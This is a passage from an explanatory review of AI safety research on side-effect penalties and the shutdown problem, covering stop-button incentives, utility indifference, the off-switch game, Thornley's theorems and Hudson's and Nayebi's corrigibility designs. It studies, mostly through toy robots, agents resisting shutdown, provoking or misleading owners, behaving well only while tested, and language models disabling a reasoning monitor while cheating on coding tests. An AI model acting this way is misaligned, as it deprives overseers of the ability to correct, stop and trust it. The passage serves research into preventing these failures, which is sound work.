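Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small levels, including versions of the box and vase problems. A planning agent with a stepwise baseline, a model of the level and 30 random auxiliary rewards got the best outcome in all five. When they changed the baseline to the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. A simpler agent that learned without a model avoided side effects with just five random auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many others.

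However, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, these penalties protect the agent's own future options. If none of the auxiliary goals depends on somebody's photographs, the agent can delete the photographs without penalty. The paper instead constrains the agent to treat the person affected acceptably while it pursues its own objective.

### From too little weight to too much

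In the level with the box, the robot again pushed the box into the corner when λ was small, because it lost less by doing so than by taking longer. When λ was above 1, the robot did not finish the level at all. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, after which the robot could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty was then λ times its total attainable utility divided by that same total, which equals λ, so finishing gave a reward of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 the robot still gained 0.33 points by finishing, but with λ above 1 it would have lost points, so it did better to stay away from the goal.

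Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the robot does something useful. This works if the robot becomes useful before it becomes destructive, as it did in the example, where the robot saved the vase and made the omelette at any weight between 20 and 500.

In SafeLife, the change is more gradual. The table shows Wainwright and Eckersley's results for levels without spawners, as percentages of the maximum possible in each level.

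| Weight | Building: task done | Building: green damage | Removing: task done | Removing: green damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 35% | 76% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 33% | 70% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21% | 70% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 13% | 49% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 27% | 13% | 53% | 10% |

The researchers judged a penalty weight of 1 to be a good compromise, although the agents still did a lot of damage. In levels with spawners, agents at a weight of 1.5 completed 3% of the building task and 1% of the removal task. In a third type of level, the agent only had to find the exit. A weight of just 0.1 cut its success rate there from 64% to 7% and did not reduce damage to green patterns, which rose slightly from 62% to 65%.

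Attainable utility preservation did better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the 30 random rewards with one auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into a single number. They compared this agent with one trained by the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
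|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Building, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Removing | About the same | About 75% |

An agent penalised for distance from the starting state usually earned nothing in the levels with spawners. The new method's results varied. In separate runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98% of the reward and just over half of the side effects, so the 28% may partly reflect which levels the program happened to generate. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on their training levels. By default, the penalty's weight rose to 0.1 during training. Agents became more cautious when it rose to 0.5 instead, and at still higher weights they stopped moving.

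### Side-effect penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still subtract a weighted measure of harm from the task reward, but some have changed the baseline or the measure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action, which can come from an existing policy. For a patient with an early-stage illness, the program could compare surgery with a less invasive treatment instead of with no treatment.

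*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Overman and Bayati object that the original method requires Q-values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and offers no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the Q-values with scores from other models and adjust the weight during use as harm occurs.

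A language model can also make the mistake of leaving the box in the corner. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a version of that level in which the short route earns 45 points and the detour 43. A hidden score deducts 10 points if the box is left in the corner. The models made several attempts and wrote rules for themselves in between. When they could see only their points, they typically took the short route, and one of their rules was "Never move away from the goal's direction."

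Gallego then added a warning after each dangerous step, without giving a reason or a number of points. Within three rounds of three attempts, all the Gemini runs and two of the three Claude runs had settled on the detour. This method needs no weight, but something has to recognise the damage and send the warning. In a test with Claude, when at least 10% of the harmless steps also set off a warning, the hidden score fell back to 35, the score for the short route.

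Other designers have returned to listing bad actions. This is easier on a computer than in an office because a program can check each command. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to carry out tasks by typing commands, and subtracted points for destructive ones such as deleting a database. Destructive actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per task. The success rate was 12% without the penalty and 10% with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop in destructive actions didn't come from doing less overall.

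When Li and Shi used a penalty with no reward for the task, success fell to zero in every run, the same problem as with the cars that stayed parked. They recommend penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing. They also keep the task reward as the main incentive and show the model some examples of good behaviour early in training. Finally, they recommend pairing each penalty with a bonus for the correct action, such as checking a condition before going ahead. That bonus has to be hard to exploit, for the same reason as the bonus for closing the cupboard door.

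*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent's aim as its proxy reward minus its side effects, but doesn't assign a number to each action's side effects. Instead, the model writes three to five safety rules before it begins a task, and a second model helps choose among possible actions. With GPT-4, now an old model, the rate of unsafe behaviour in simulated tasks fell from 22% to 7%. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that work outside the model, including one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Like relative reachability, such a guard limits irreversible change, but it doesn't require weighing damage against reward.

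Side effects remain common in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as damage. This method covers damage that nobody foresaw, but someone has to write a list for every task.

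The models made unauthorised changes in 15% of runs, and in 13% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They did so most often when the request was ambiguous. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan and there are two such emails, the agent might send one without asking which. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 24% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. In a smaller test, telling three of the models to confirm actions before taking them cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points.

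## A tea-making robot rewarded for being switched off

If penalties fail to prevent damage, a robot's owner can still switch it off, provided the robot doesn't interfere. In *AI "stop button" problem*, a video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, Miles (2017) used a tea-making robot to explain why a robot might interfere.

The robot earns points only for fetching its owner a cup of tea. If a baby is in its path, it has no reason to go around, just as the box-moving robot had no reason to go around the vase. If the owner reaches for the stop button, the robot earns more by fighting the owner off, because it can't make tea once it has been stopped.

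To keep the robot from resisting shutdown, its designers could give it points for stopping when someone presses the button, but a large enough reward leads it to press the button itself. Suppose the tea is worth 10 points. If stopping is worth 5, the robot still gains 5 by keeping the owner away from the button. If stopping is also worth 10, it no longer gains by doing so, but pressing the button itself is quicker and easier than making tea. If the tea takes 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the tea is worth about 8.3 points at the start, while an immediate press is worth the full 10. The robot therefore switches itself off at once instead of making tea. With a stop reward above 10, it would press the button even if it could make tea instantly.

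The owner could move the button out of the robot's reach, but the robot would still gain by influencing whoever can press it. If stopping is worth less than the tea, the robot can keep the owner from pressing the button by being careful around the baby while the owner is testing it. Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem*, a written summary of the video, calls this "Volkswagen" behaviour, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. If stopping is worth more than the tea, the robot can alarm the owner into pressing the button. Keeping the button secret may not work for long, since a robot that understands people well will probably realise they have some way to stop it.

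### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already put the problem in mathematical form in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when the people in charge correct it or shut it down. They study the shutdown button as a simple model of correction in general, and don't expect engineers to use these methods to fit powerful systems with literal buttons.

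Their designer begins with two *utility functions*, which assign a number to each complete outcome, much as the return does for an episode. One covers the robot's ordinary task and may contain mistakes. The other covers shutting down safely. The designer has to combine them so that the agent

1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent a press,
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it,
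4. builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise does its ordinary task as well as it can.

In the model, the agent acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. The simplest way to combine its goals is to give it the ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Once someone has pressed the button, the agent does best by shutting down. The problem arises with its first action, which can change the chance that someone presses the button.

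### A stop reward that is too small or too large

Suppose tea is worth 10 points and the owner will press the button half the time. The robot can block the button so that nobody can press it, or provoke the owner so that a press is certain. Either action takes time and makes the tea worth 1 point less.

If the stop reward is c, the robot earns 5 + c/2 on average by leaving the button alone and 9 by blocking it. It earns c by provoking a press, because it never makes the tea and so never loses the point.

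| Stop reward | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 | Block |
| 7 | 8.5 | 9 | 7 | Block |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Leave alone |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9 | 11 | Provoke |

Blocking the button earns the robot more than leaving it alone when 9 is greater than 5 + c/2, where c is the stop reward. This is true when c is below 8. Provoking a press is best when c is above 10, so the robot leaves the button alone only if c is between 8 and 10.

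Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent will make a button press less likely if it can, even if this makes it worse at its task, whenever the stop reward is below a certain level (Theorem 1). They also prove that it will make a press more likely if it can, even if this makes it worse at its task, whenever the stop reward is above a certain level (Theorem 2).

The safe range for the stop reward changes with the value of the tea. When tea is worth 14, the range is 12 to 14, and when it is worth 6, the range is 4 to 6. If a designer fixes the stop reward at 9, the robot behaves well on an ordinary day. When guests are coming and tea is worth 14, the robot blocks the button and earns 13 points instead of 11.5. When the milk has run out and tea is worth 6, it provokes someone into pressing the button and earns 9 points instead of 7.5.

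The range also depends on how easily the robot can interfere. If the robot loses k points of tea by blocking and the owner would otherwise press with probability p, the lower limit is the value of the tea minus k/p. Halving the loss to 0.5 points narrows the range to between 9 and 10, and if the robot loses nothing by blocking, only a stop reward of 10 or more prevents it. A more capable robot would presumably find ways to interfere while losing fewer points, so its designer would have less room for error. If the owner presses only one time in ten, the robot gains nothing by losing a point to block, even if the stop reward is zero. A badly chosen stop reward therefore matters most for a robot that people often need to stop.

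The upper limit rises a little if provoking people doesn't always work. If provoking them raises the chance of a press only to 75%, the limit is 11 instead of 10, because the robot sometimes ends up making the tea and scores one point less for having provoked them. Above the limit, a robot that can't reach its own button may be dangerous because, as Soares and colleagues point out, it might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

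Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses using this incentive by making shutdown an AI system's main goal, a proposal he calls unorthodox. If people plan to shut a system down once it becomes dangerously capable, it may already be able to stop them by then. A system whose main goal was shutdown would have a reason to use those same abilities to switch itself off. Its designers would still have to make sure that frightening people wasn't the easiest way for it to get switched off.

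### Penalties for interfering with the button

The designer could instead leave the stop reward at zero and subtract points for interfering. Before the penalty, the robot gains 4 points by blocking, since it earns 9 instead of 5, so a penalty above 4 deters any kind of blocking it covers. But if the robot finds a method the designer didn't list, such as misleading the owner about where the baby is, it still gains by using that method, even if it earns 3 fewer points for tea as a result.

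An agent whose goal differs from the one its programmers intended does better if they believe the two match. Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception mainly because they leave this incentive in place and add another, to look for ways of influencing the programmers that fall outside the definition of "deception". They also argue that it is a mistake to build a program that searches for ways to harm its makers, even if the makers expect the search to fail. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

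Soares and colleagues offer this as an argument about good design, without a formal proof. It matters most for agents that can find options nobody foresaw. If a tea robot had only one way to block its button, one well-chosen penalty would stop it from doing so. They also say that simple agents are easy to program to shut down.

### Matching the two payoffs

A robot has no reason to interfere with its button if stopping is always worth exactly as much as carrying on. *Utility indifference*, a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, adjusts the stop reward to keep the two equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent whose button someone has pressed receives the utility of shutting down plus a correction:

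f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the robot's first action, U_N is the utility of the ordinary task, U_S is the utility of shutting down, and E is the average the robot expects. The first term compensates the robot for the tea it would have made, and the second cancels the utility it expects from the shutdown itself.

When tea is worth 10, the robot expects 10 points whether or not the owner presses the button. When tea is worth 14 or 6, the reward after a press changes to match. If the robot gives up a point of tea to block or provoke a press, it expects 9 either way, so it does neither. The correction doesn't depend on the robot's second action, so after a press it still does best by shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any reward, however small, just to change the chance of a press.

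But they also prove that before it sees the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody will ever press it, which leads to two faults.

One is that the agent won't spend anything to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. Suppose the tea robot builds a trolley to carry the cups. Making the trolley stop after a press costs 0.1 points of tea. If the trolley keeps rolling, the utility of the shutdown is −1,000 instead of 0. The robot's payoffs after a press are then

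with the safeguard: 0 + (9.9 − 0) = 9.9

without it: −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10

The correction cancels the disaster's effect on the robot's total reward, so the robot leaves out the safeguard to save a tenth of a point. This happens however small the saving and however bad the shutdown (Theorem 6). Soares and colleagues think this fault will be hard to repair, because the cancelling is central to the method.

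The other fault is that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it gets bad news. In the paper's example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. But it can build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after a press too. Building the arm raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

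The tea robot would do the same with a kettle that works half the time. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to breaking things whenever the kettle failed, so that the owner would press it. It would also have a reason to remove anything that made the owner more likely to press the button when the kettle worked, including any habit of doing so.

Researchers have tried other ways of balancing the payoffs. The online reference article *Utility indifference*, on Arbital, describes an agent that always gives a weight of 25% to the case where the button is pressed, however likely a press really is. That agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as though it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed leaving the causal link between the ticket and the button out of the agent's calculation. According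 to Arbital, researchers suspect that the agent might then give almost no probability to what is really happening.

Some learning agents are already indifferent in a limited sense. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied whether agents that can't rewrite themselves learn to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, a standard Q-learning agent doesn't, because it values each state by the best action available there. An interruption therefore doesn't lower its estimate of the state where the interruption happened. This result is useful for a robot in training, but it doesn't cover one that builds a trolley or changes its own program.

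*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a later design in which the agent neither gains nor loses utility when someone presses its button. The agent prefers to spend its physical resources on its task, such as making cars, because it gains nothing by pressing or disabling the button. The paper warns that a clever attacker could still create conditions that give the agent a reason to do either. In one version of the button, a control centre keeps sending signed messages, and the agent stops when they cease. An agent that got the centre's private key could build a fake centre and keep receiving messages, so people would need to make such an attack very resource-intensive.

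### A robot that is unsure what people want

All these designs assume that the robot knows its reward. In a follow-up video, Computerphile's *Stop Button Solution?* (2017), Miles discussed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. The robot uses the person's actions as evidence about the reward.

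*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to the stop button. The robot has a plan. It can bypass the owner and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the owner about the plan and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to both of them, so the robot gets no reward for stopping.

Suppose the robot gives a 90% chance that its way to the kettle is clear, in which case fetching the tea is worth 10 points to the owner. It gives a 10% chance that it will hit the baby, which is worth −50. Going ahead at once is then worth

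0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If the robot waits, an owner who can see the baby will stop it in the bad case and let it continue in the good one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The robot gains 5 points by leaving its off switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than going ahead or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The result depends on the owner pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning struck the switch at random, waiting would give the robot a mixture of going ahead and stopping, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the indifference results of Soares and colleagues, in which the robot has nothing to learn from a press.

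Real owners make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. The table shows how often the tea robot's owner can choose wrongly before the robot does better by going ahead at once than by waiting. The figures are for an owner who is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the baby is in danger.

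| Robot's estimate of the chance of hitting the baby | Going ahead at once | Waiting for an owner who is never wrong | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

The surer the robot is that its plan is good, the fewer mistakes by its owner it takes for the robot to bypass them. A robot that is certain what its plan is worth has no reason to wait for its owner's decision unless the owner never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error differently, assuming that people are more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

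The game also assumes that the owner can see what matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the person and the robot different partial views, and proves that the robot may have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, the robot might see that someone has just picked the baby up, while the owner, in another room, still expects an accident and would press the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights another condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted. If the robot can find out elsewhere what it would learn from the owner's decision, it may do better to disable the switch, get that information, and decide for itself.

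The off-switch game shows that an agent can have a reason to accept shutdown without a stop reward or a penalty for interfering. But the robot in the game differs from Miles's robot in its aim as well as its uncertainty. It aims for whatever the owner values, so hitting the baby counts against its plan from the start. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents in practice normally treat their goal as settled, though it acknowledges rival views.

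### When the robot has the wrong reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) asked what happens when the robot's own program contains a mistake. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Carey's examples, a robot chooses between a safe job worth 1 point to a person and a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The robot is supposed to learn which value applies from the person's instructions.

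In 10% of cases, however, the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates that the risky job is worth 54 points when it is really worth −50. By the robot's figures, the risky job is then worth at least 2 points whatever the person wants, so no instruction will make it take the safe one. With a faulty robot, the risky job is a disaster for the person 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The person gains at most 2 points in the other cases, so a faulty robot does more harm than good overall.

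Carey then adds a place where the person can order the robot to shut down before any harm occurs, and tries several ways of making it comply.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| The program forces it to obey | Shuts down | At least 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can go around the place where the button works | Goes around | Negative |
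| The same, with 100 points for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot with no fault | 0 |
| The same, with a stop reward equal to what it expected from continuing, and a cost of 0.01 for going around | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but with a gain of 0.01 for going around | Goes around | Negative |

The 100-point reward has the same problem as the tea robot's large stop reward, because even a robot that would have done useful work prefers to shut down. The last two designs are a simple form of utility indifference, in which a difference of 0.02 points decides whether the person can stop the robot. Carey thinks a small gain from going around is just as realistic as a small cost. For instance, the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

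Carey chose the 10% error rate for illustration, so these examples don't show how often such failures would happen. But they do show that the theorem about deference depends on the robot's reward function being correct, apart from the parts the robot is uncertain about. This is a problem because people want a stop button for when something else has failed, and that may be the reward function. To meet the condition in general, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which Carey considers impossible to compute. Carey would prefer a system that shuts down under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified part of its program working correctly. The design that forces the robot to obey comes closest to this, but it works only until the robot finds a way around it.

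### Preferring one outcome of the button

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves similar results for a wider class of agents. In his basic case, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, so interfering uses no resources.

Thornley's First Theorem says that an agent which prefers what happens without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent which prefers what happens after a press will reliably try to cause one. The theorem applies to agents that meet six conditions:

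- Their preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- They think at least one step ahead.
- They don't mind, for its own sake, having tried to interfere with the button.
- They don't care about shifts of probability between prospects they rank equally.
- Their preferences are transitive, so if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
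- They prefer a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

The tea robot gets 10 points for making tea and 9 for being switched off. It leaves the off button alone when it would lose a point for blocking it. If there is no penalty for blocking, the robot prevents the press, because making tea earns it more than being switched off.

The conclusion is unsurprising, because an agent that prefers one outcome and can make it more likely without giving anything up will do so unless it has some special reason not to. Thornley values the theorem because it shows where to look for that reason. An agent that has such a preference but leaves its button alone must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, so designers can take each condition and ask whether an agent could violate it and still be useful.

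Designers could also try to build an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. It might discover anywhere from 0 to 5 facts before an early shutdown, or from 0 to 5 in a longer run, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If its preferences are transitive and *complete*, meaning that it ranks every pair of prospects as better, worse or equal, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

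The Third Theorem covers interference that requires the agent to sacrifice something. Thornley gives the example of an agent patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. The agent is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for one more step without discovering anything. Such an agent will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

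Engineers could try to break one of the six conditions by subtracting reward each time the agent interferes with its button, until it avoids doing so. Thornley thinks this training could be part of a solution but can't give real assurance. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, make threats, enlist other agents or build a decoy button. Engineers could train it against each of these, but they couldn't tell whether it had learned a general aversion to interfering or just a list of forbidden methods. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. This objection is close to the one Soares and colleagues raised against penalties, but applied to a trained agent. It depends on engineers being unable to tell much about what an agent has learned, so better methods of inspection would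 weaken it.

Thornley's own suggestion is to give up complete preferences, an approach that researchers have since tried on trained agents.

### What a request to stop can change

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much Thornley's proof shows about the danger people most fear, which is an agent that resists shutdown when its actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He doesn't dispute the proof itself.

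Thorstad's objection concerns the difference between unconditional and conditional preferences. He gives the example of his dog picking up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but when Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers not to eat it and lets go. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent does about its shutdown button before anyone has asked it to shut down, and Thorstad argues that a request can change that behaviour in two ways.

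First, a request to shut down can give the robot evidence that continuing would cause harm. Suppose the tea robot loses 50 points for hitting the baby and estimates the chance of doing so at 1%. Fetching the tea is then worth 9.4 points on average, and shutting down is worth 0. When the owner shouts at it to stop, the robot raises its estimate to 50%, which lowers the average value of fetching the tea to −20. Shutting down is now the better option, even though the robot's rewards don't penalise interfering with the button itself. Thorstad cites the off-switch game as a standard model of this effect.

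Second, an agent may care about respecting people's requests. Such an agent can be indifferent to interfering with a button that nobody has mentioned, and still prefer to obey a request. Once someone makes a request, the agent no longer meets Thornley's condition that an agent doesn't mind having interfered.

Thorstad accepts that neither effect would help with an agent that is badly confused about what people want or doesn't care. But he thinks anyone who expects a catastrophe has to argue separately that the agent would be like this. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but wouldn't eat him, and that an agent with this failing is a long way from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

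The reply works best for agents that already give some weight to human welfare and understand the request. It doesn't help Carey's faulty robot, which takes in the same instructions as a working robot but still calculates that the risky job is worth doing. It also doesn't help the robot in Miles's story, whose reward counts only tea. Even if that robot is certain it will hit the baby, it loses no reward by continuing, and the owner's shout mainly warns it that someone is about to reach for the button.

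## Agents trained to accept shutdown without being paid for it

The tea robot either resisted shutdown or pressed its own shutdown button, depending on how much reward its designers gave it for stopping. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) sets up the same problem on a small grid. To reach its target, an agent must cross a tile that may send it a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid stops the tile from sending requests.

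If the agent earns points only for reaching the target, it does best by walking straight there and ignoring any request. If the designer forbids or penalises refusal, the agent does best by detouring to press the button, so that no request ever comes. If the designer rewards it enough for accepting shutdown, it does best by going back over the tile until a request arrives. The designer could penalise both refusing and pressing the button, but as with the tea robot, the agent might find a method the designer didn't list.

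### Scoring an action as if the agent had refused

Hudson's solution converts almost any reward into one that trains an agent to accept shutdown. Suppose the target is worth 32 points, the discount factor is 0.95 and the tile sends a request 90% of the time, as in Hudson's experiments. Suppose also that the straight route takes five steps and the route past the button takes nine. For simplicity, the table treats each route as a single choice.

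| Choice | Original reward | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 2.6 | 34.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 21.2 | 29.2 |

The designer first gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown without losing points, so that it can take any action while either refusing or accepting shutdown. The agent then loses about 5 points by taking the detour and gains nothing, because it can get the same protection by refusing.

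Next, the designer scores both versions of an action by the return the agent would expect under the original reward if it refused. Going straight now scores 26.1 even if the agent accepts requests. The accepting version also gets a small bonus, δ, which is 8 points here:

score of accepting = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

score of refusing = Q(s, a, refuse)

Here Q(s, a, refuse) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and refusing any request.

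Finally, the designer sets the agent's discount factor to zero, so the agent picks the action with the highest score at each step. It can still follow a long route well, because each score includes a prediction of the long-run return under the original reward.

The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept a shutdown request, whether or not one arrives, so the bonus gives it no reason to return to the tile. If the agent has crossed the tile without a request and is two steps from the target, continuing scores 30.4 + 8 and turning back scores 27.4 + 8. The 8-point bonus is the same either way, so it doesn't affect where the agent goes. If the designer instead gave 128 points for each accepted shutdown, stepping back onto the tile would be worth about 115 points and continuing about 30.

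This works only if the agent is short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 8 points per step would be worth 160 points if it continued forever, five times as much as the target. The agent would then put off reaching the target, just as the kitchen robot put off docking. An agent with a discount factor of zero gives no weight to future bonuses, so it has no such reason to delay.

The bonus therefore never conflicts with the task. In theory any positive bonus works, whereas the tea robot's stop reward had to fall within a narrow range. Hudson proves that the converted reward makes the agent accept requests and, until one comes, do its task as well as it would with the original reward.

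The proof depends on several assumptions. Preventing a request must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly, or the agent may prevent it anyway. The original reward must not assign value to the agent's own survival or goals for their own sake. The results of an action must depend on the action, not on the goal behind it. The agent also has to predict what would happen if it refused, so it needs some experience of refusing during training.

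Hudson extends the scheme to machines the agent builds, such as the tea robot's trolley, by penalising actions that create disobedient machines. The designer then has to know which actions would do this, so the problem of making a complete list comes back.

### What the trained agents did

Hudson's first experiment used two tiles that could shut the agent down. The designer had approved only one as a shutdown channel, and the agent was supposed to disable the other. Hudson trained 64 agents with each design. The table shows what the agents did at the approved tile when both tiles were active at the start.

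| Design | Accepted shutdown | Refused | Pressed the button | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| 2 points for accepting | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| 128 points for accepting | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |
| Converted reward | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |

The tile sent requests only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. When the approved tile was switched off, the agents with the converted reward always reached the target.

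The agents that could not refuse shutdown made the predicted detour, but the agents offered 128 points for shutting down did not go back to the tile. They mostly refused to shut down, although shutdown was worth four times as much as the target. All the agents had first practised the routes while refusing requests, so those offered 128 points may not have trained for long enough to discover the shutdown reward. The experiment shows that agents can learn the converted reward quickly, but not what a fully trained agent would do for a large shutdown reward.

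In a second experiment, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents that could not refuse updates picked only 0.33 supervised fruits per run, compared with 7.8 for agents with the original reward, and a third fewer ripe fruits. Agents given 64 points per update accepted an update in 96% of these runs, compared with 98% for agents with the converted reward. Where fruit was scarce, the figures were 74% and 95%.

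Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using instructions instead of training. The models had to cheat on coding tests while a monitor read their reasoning, and they could switch the monitor off. They switched it off 73% of the time when their goal was to pass without getting caught. The rate fell to 1% when Hudson told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". Because the prompt itself forbids disabling the monitor, the result is weak evidence of what a model would learn from the converted reward.

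### Putting obedience above the task

Hudson's bonus rewards an agent for allowing a stop, not for being stopped. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does the same with a more elaborate reward. In the basic version, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop its plan. It has five separate rewards, which Nayebi calls heads. In order of importance, they are for

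1. waiting for approval,
2. keeping the off switch working,
3. telling the truth,
4. having little effect on what else it could achieve, a version of attainable utility preservation, and
5. doing the task.

The first head gives 1 point for waiting and subtracts 1 for acting or switching off without approval. The assistant gets the point whichever answer the person gives.

The agent multiplies each head by a weight and adds the results. Nayebi makes the gaps between the weights so large that no gain on the lower heads can make up for disobedience. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. By acting without approval, the assistant loses 146 points on the first head. It could gain at most 145 points elsewhere, with 84 for truthfulness, 41 for low impact and 20 for the task.

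These weights depend on the limit of 10 points for the task. If guests are coming and the task reward can range from −14 to 14 points, the possible gain rises to 153 and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer therefore has to know the highest and lowest possible task rewards in advance.

Nayebi also proves that no single summed reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. These environments have three features:

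- Shutting down earns 0 points for ever.
- The agent can rewrite its reward to a constant that is more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some catastrophes earn a positive reward, because the reward function is wrong about them.

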